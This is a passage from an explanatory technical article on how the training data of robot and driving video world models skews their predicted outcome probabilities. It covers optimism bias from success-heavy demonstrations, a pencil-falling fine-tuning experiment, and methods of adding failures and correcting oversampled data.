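Small probabilities are a bigger problem for a robot. Mistaking a 2% risk for 0.5% was enough to send the delivery robot into the road, but it can change the outside rate by at most 1.5 percentage points. With 200 recordings, chance alone typically moves the rate by more than 2 points, so a model that makes this mistake could easily pass.

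The cases also don't test everything a simulator needs to do. They come from US cities and include at most two seconds of past video. The models didn't have to respond to a robot's actions, which a simulator for testing driving programs must do. The eleven models did not include Waymo's or Wayve's.

DriveOddsBench does not cover blind corners. It requires another vehicle to be visible at the end of the input, stand at least 20 pixels tall in the picture and have at least five laser scanner points on it. A vehicle behind a wall meets none of these conditions. Researchers could extend the method by measuring how long it takes for a car to come out of the side street in the real recording and in each generated one. In most recordings no car would come, and if none came in the generated videos either, all 17 values would be tied and that recording would provide almost no information. If a car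 appears in 1% of cases, only about two of 200 recordings would contain one, so researchers would need thousands, including those in which the street stays empty. The Porsche headlight recordings would be unsuitable because the team selected scenes in which a vehicle arrives.

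## How training data sets the odds of an imagined outcome

A video model learns how often things happen from its training recordings. Most recordings of robot arms show successful attempts at a task, so the model may generate a success where a real arm would fail. In an example from *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a real arm reaches for a piece of fruit, closes its gripper and misses. A model given the same first image and arm movements generates a convincing video of the arm lifting the fruit.

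### Accurate arms and inaccurate objects

WorldOracle, a benchmark from the robot maker AgiBot, Nvidia and several universities, repeats this comparison on 335 recordings of two kinds of robot and of human hands. The tasks are picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening or closing drawers. Most recordings last about two minutes and contain several attempts. About 40% of attempts failed when a person was in control.

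For the last frame of each attempt, the language model GPT-5.5 writes statements about the real picture, such as "The banana is on the table", and then checks whether they hold in the generated one. Another score measures how closely the arm and the objects keep to their real positions. Duan and colleagues tested seven models, five of them on the AgiBot robot (all scores run from 0 to 100):

| Model | Correct outcomes, first 30 s | Correct outcomes, whole recording | Correct positions, first 30 s |
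| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 81.4 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 54.0 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 54.0 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 53.1 | 33.4 | 67.4 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.1 |

The other two models, JointControlVideo and OSCAR, generate human hands.

The position score hides a large gap between arms and objects in all seven models. Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 on the arm but 45.4 on the objects, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Some gap is expected, because the input specifies how the arm moves and the model has to work out what the object does. But a good arm score is weak evidence that the model predicted the outcome correctly. In one generated video, the arm stayed close to its real path but left open a drawer that the real robot had closed.

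These scores average over successful and failed attempts, so they don't show whether the models' mistakes lean towards success.

### Whether successful demonstrations cause the error

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, tested for that directly by giving models actions that should fail. They call the tendency to show success anyway "optimism bias", and propose that a model trained mostly on successes behaves roughly like this:

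$$P(\text{video} \mid \text{image, action}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{video} \mid \text{image}) \times P_{\text{residual}}(\text{video} \mid \text{image, action})$$

The first factor reflects what usually happened in similar scenes, and the second reflects how well the video fits the action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of similar demonstrations succeeded, and that a clumsy grasp fits a failure four times as well as a success (0.8 versus 0.2). Multiplying the factors gives 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for success and 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for failure, so the model would show a success in 0.19 / 0.23, or about 83%, of its videos.

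Yang and colleagues found optimism bias in all 12 model configurations they tested, and larger models didn't reliably follow actions better. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper gives one model's rate as 62.1% in the text and 35.7% in a table. Neither MiraBench nor WorldOracle varied the share of successes in the training data to see what changed, so the cause of the bias is inferred. Duan and colleagues adapted the models to the AgiBot robot using recordings in which about 20% of the attempts were failed or poor. They present their explanations of the results as hypotheses.

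*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if every starting situation in a dataset comes with only one action, a model that ignores the action can fit the outcomes as well as one that uses it. Training on such data may still produce a model that uses the action. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) describes a model that was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations but still generated realistic failures, such as an arm stopping short of its target.

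Some errors look more like PSI's motion collapse than an imagined success. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five pretrained models on simulated grasps, about half of them related to failures. In the generated videos, objects tended to stay near their starting positions even when they tipped or slid in the simulation. The best model's error was only 10.4% lower than the error from repeating the first frame, and two models did worse than this baseline.

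*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the cause. The researchers, some of whom also created C3, trained the same video model on either six hours of human demonstrations or six hours of unsupervised robot play. During play, a vision-language model suggested tasks and a control program attempted them, often clumsily. Compared with the demonstrations, play data lowered LPIPS, a measure of the perceptual difference between generated and real video, by about 18% for missed grasps and 13% for slips, but only 2% for successes. The type of data therefore matters, although play differed from the demonstrations in its variety of contacts as well as its share of failures.

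### Five mixtures of falling pencils

Pu and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment in PAWBench, where Wan 2.2 had responded too weakly to a pencil's tilt. They fine-tuned five versions of Wan 2.2 on videos of falling pencils. The versions differed only in the share of pencils that fell left. The team then generated 50 videos from each of the two earlier images, the upright pencil (correct odds 50/50) and the left-leaning one (100/0). The table gives the total variation distance from those odds, multiplied by 100:

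| Training videos in which the pencil falls left | Upright pencil | Leaning pencil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 17.3 | 41.3 |
| 0% | 50.0 | 97.2 |
| 20% | 17.6 | 50.0 |
| 50% | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| 80% | 48.0 | 0.0 |
| 100% | 50.0 | 0.0 |

A larger share of left falls in training produced more left falls in both scenes, and no version got both scenes right. At 80%, the leaning pencil always fell left, as it should, but the upright one also fell left in 98% of its videos.

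Training on the even mixture did not produce even odds either. The upright pencil then fell left about 74% of the time and the leaning one 81%, compared with 33% and 59% before any fine-tuning. The difference between the two scenes, which should be 50 percentage points, therefore shrank from 26 to about 8. Some of that may be chance, since there were at most 50 readable videos per scene, but there is no sign that the extra training made the model more sensitive to the tilt.

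### Why rebalancing moves every scene together

In a simple model, rebalancing multiplies the odds of a left fall by the same factor in every scene, so one adjustment can't fix both pencils. Wan 2.2 started with odds of a left fall of 16 to 33 for the upright pencil and 27 to 19 for the leaning one. A factor of about 2.1 makes the upright pencil's odds even, but the leaning pencil then falls left only 75% of the time. Raising the leaning pencil to 99% takes a factor of about 70, which makes the upright one fall left 97% of the time. Real fine-tuning doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the table shows the same pattern.

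The overall share of left falls also doesn't determine which pencils fell left. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of upright and leaning pencils, and 75% of all pencils fall left. Upright pencils might fall left half the time and leaning ones always, or both kinds might fall left 75% of the time. To learn the difference, a model needs examples that pair each starting position with its outcomes, and its training has to make it use the tilt. Pu and colleagues varied only the overall share, so their experiment doesn't show how well such pairing would work.

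Adding training footage of cars approaching a blind corner would tend to raise the model's estimate of the probability that a car is coming, in a deserted yard as well as on a busy street. The extra footage alone would not teach the model that a spreading reflection is stronger evidence of a car than a flicker.

Models of robot arms have a similar weakness. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) let control programs act inside seven world models and compared the results with a conventional simulator. They looked for small changes in an object's position, angle or size that sharply reduced a program's success rate in the simulator. On one group of two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the effect. The models' rates of specific failures, such as choosing the wrong object or dropping the right one, were also off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average,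 depending on the model. A company that relied on such a model might wrongly conclude that its robot can cope with a moved basket.

### Objects the model has never seen

The training data may also lack an object altogether. In *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on 500 runs of a robot arm tasked with moving a green pepper from a cutting board to a pan in a toy kitchen. They then added objects that were not in the training data, including a kettle, a cardboard box and a pressure cooker.

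The new objects warped or vanished within a few predicted frames, and they also made the model's predictions of familiar things worse. In one case the pepper disappeared. In another, the model predicted success for a plan that would have failed to pick up the pepper. A shortage of failures in the training data probably doesn't explain this, because 300 of the 500 runs were random movements.

C3 would mark such regions as uncertain. Chen and colleagues instead change the model's input while the robot is running:

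1. The world model predicts the result of a familiar movement, and GPT-4o compares an early frame with a later one to find objects that have warped or vanished.
2. Other networks cut those objects out of the camera image and fill the gaps with plausible background.
3. The world model predicts each candidate plan again, starting from the cleaned image.
4. The program pastes the missing objects back into every predicted frame at their estimated depth, so that the gripper can pass in front of them or behind them.
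5. A vision-language model rejects plans that look unsafe and chooses the best of the rest.

The pasted objects can't move, so the gripper may appear to pass through a kettle. That is good enough for choosing a plan, because the robot should reject any plan that touches the kettle.

The team ran ten real trials with each method:

| Method | Success | Collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model alone | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
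| Reject predictions too far from the training data | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Remove the objects, predict, paste them back | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

If the correction had no effect, a success gap this large in its favour would occur by chance about 3% of the time, and a collision gap this large about 15% of the time. Familiar objects also looked more accurate in the corrected videos. With the new objects masked out of both the real and predicted frames, structural similarity (1 is a perfect match) rose from 0.63 to 0.79.

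This method works only for unfamiliar objects that stay still and have nothing to do with the task. At the corner, the unfamiliar object might be the reflection. If it faded in the predicted frames, the program would remove it, and the world model would then predict what would happen on a dry, dark street. Pasting the reflection back would make it visible again, but the prediction would still leave out the car that caused it.

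### Failures recorded from the same starting point

Several groups have tried to improve the data instead. Xu and colleagues take a successful demonstration and alter the arm's movements from some point on, for example by loosening the grip or letting go too early. They run every altered version, in a simulator or on a real arm, and record what happens. The resulting dataset contains different actions from the same start, with both successes and failures, which ordinary demonstrations lack.

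They tested the method on a model that predicts a value for each plan, where higher means more likely to succeed. The table shows its results on 484 simulated action sequences that had failed:

| Added training data | Training steps | Failures valued above 0.5, % | Average value of successes minus failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17,500 | 79.5 | 0.003 |
| Extra copies of failures already in the data | 17,500 | 78.3 | 0.004 |
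| Altered demonstrations | 17,500 | 30.2 | 0.282 |
| 140 new failures by the control program | 7,500 | 66.9 | 0.014 |
| 140 failures from altered demonstrations | 7,500 | 46.9 | 0.124 |

Repeating old failures hardly helped. The two shorter runs used the same successful altered demonstrations. In these runs, the failures from altered demonstrations produced a gap about nine times as large as the new failures did. The two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so the shared starting point may not be the only reason for the larger gap.

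A model can give high values to fewer failures just by giving lower values to everything, including successes. In the longest run with altered demonstrations, the share of successful sequences valued at 0.5 or below rose from 31% to 38%. On a harder group of tasks, the model gave only 2.5% of failures a high value, but it also gave 99.4% of successes a low value. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both errors, and they don't treat the value as a calibrated probability.

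In a test with a real robot arm moving a cup, a video model trained only on successes was given 30 failed action sequences. For 27 of them, it generated endings closer to success than to failure. Training with altered demonstrations reduced that number to 10. The better predictions did not improve average task success in simulation, which was 96.6% with the altered demonstrations and 96.8% without them.

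Zhao and colleagues produced their failures entirely in simulation by shifting, rotating or mistiming grasps in 62,000 runs. They also added training terms that track points on the object's surface and give more weight to the small area where the gripper meets the object. For Cosmos 3 Nano, the average error in an object's position fell by 28% overall and by 35% for objects outside the training set. When two actions started from the same image, the error in the predicted difference between their results fell by 43%. Similarity to real robot video also improved slightly, although the training used no real video.

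Training on more failures can make some predictions worse, though. Zhao and colleagues found that a version trained only on successful holding best predicted objects that stay in the gripper. Adding failed grasps with a closed gripper to the training data cut the error on such failures by 18%, but raised the error on successful holding by about 3%.

Adding failed runs to a world model's training data may improve a robot's behaviour only slightly. In *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026), adding 8,000 failed runs raised a pushing robot's average success rate from 17.3% to 18.5%, a gain smaller than the spread between repeated runs. The success rate of a robot that imitated the same recordings directly fell from 15.1% to 13.6%.

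### Oversampling rare events and correcting for it

Failures make up about 22% of Zhao and colleagues' simulated runs but nearly half of the segments they used for training. Yin and colleagues likewise sample rare interactions more often as training goes on. Both choices give the model more examples of events that would otherwise be rare in its training data, but changing how often those events appear also changes the odds the model learns.

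If engineers oversample purely by outcome, the distortion has a simple form. Suppose a car comes in 1% of all recorded moments at blind corners, and the engineers repeat those recordings until they make up half the dataset. A model that learned this dataset perfectly would multiply the true odds of a car by 99 in every scene:

| True probability of a car | Model's probability after oversampling |
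| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 67% |

A robot that acted on the right-hand column without correcting it would wait at nearly every corner. Dividing the odds by 99 recovers the true probabilities. The headlight detector's score would need a similar adjustment for a quiet road.

With that correction, oversampling could even ease the problem of counting rare samples. To be right about 95% of the time, a robot needs about 600 generated videos to tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, but only about 25 to tell 33% from 67%.

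The correction removes only the distortion that the engineers introduced. If the model draws a car in 20% of its videos when it should draw one in 67%, dividing the odds by 99 gives a risk of 0.25% instead of 2%, and the robot drives into the road. The engineers also need to know how often cars really come, which requires recordings of all the moments when none came.

The factor of 99 is right only if the extra recordings resemble ordinary ones in everything except how often a car appears. Repeating ordinary recordings meets this condition but adds no new examples. A simulator could add variety by showing the same corner many times with a car, a faulty lamp or neither behind the wall. But if the simulated reflections looked even slightly different from real ones, the model could learn to recognize the simulator instead of the car, and no single factor would correct its odds on a real street.
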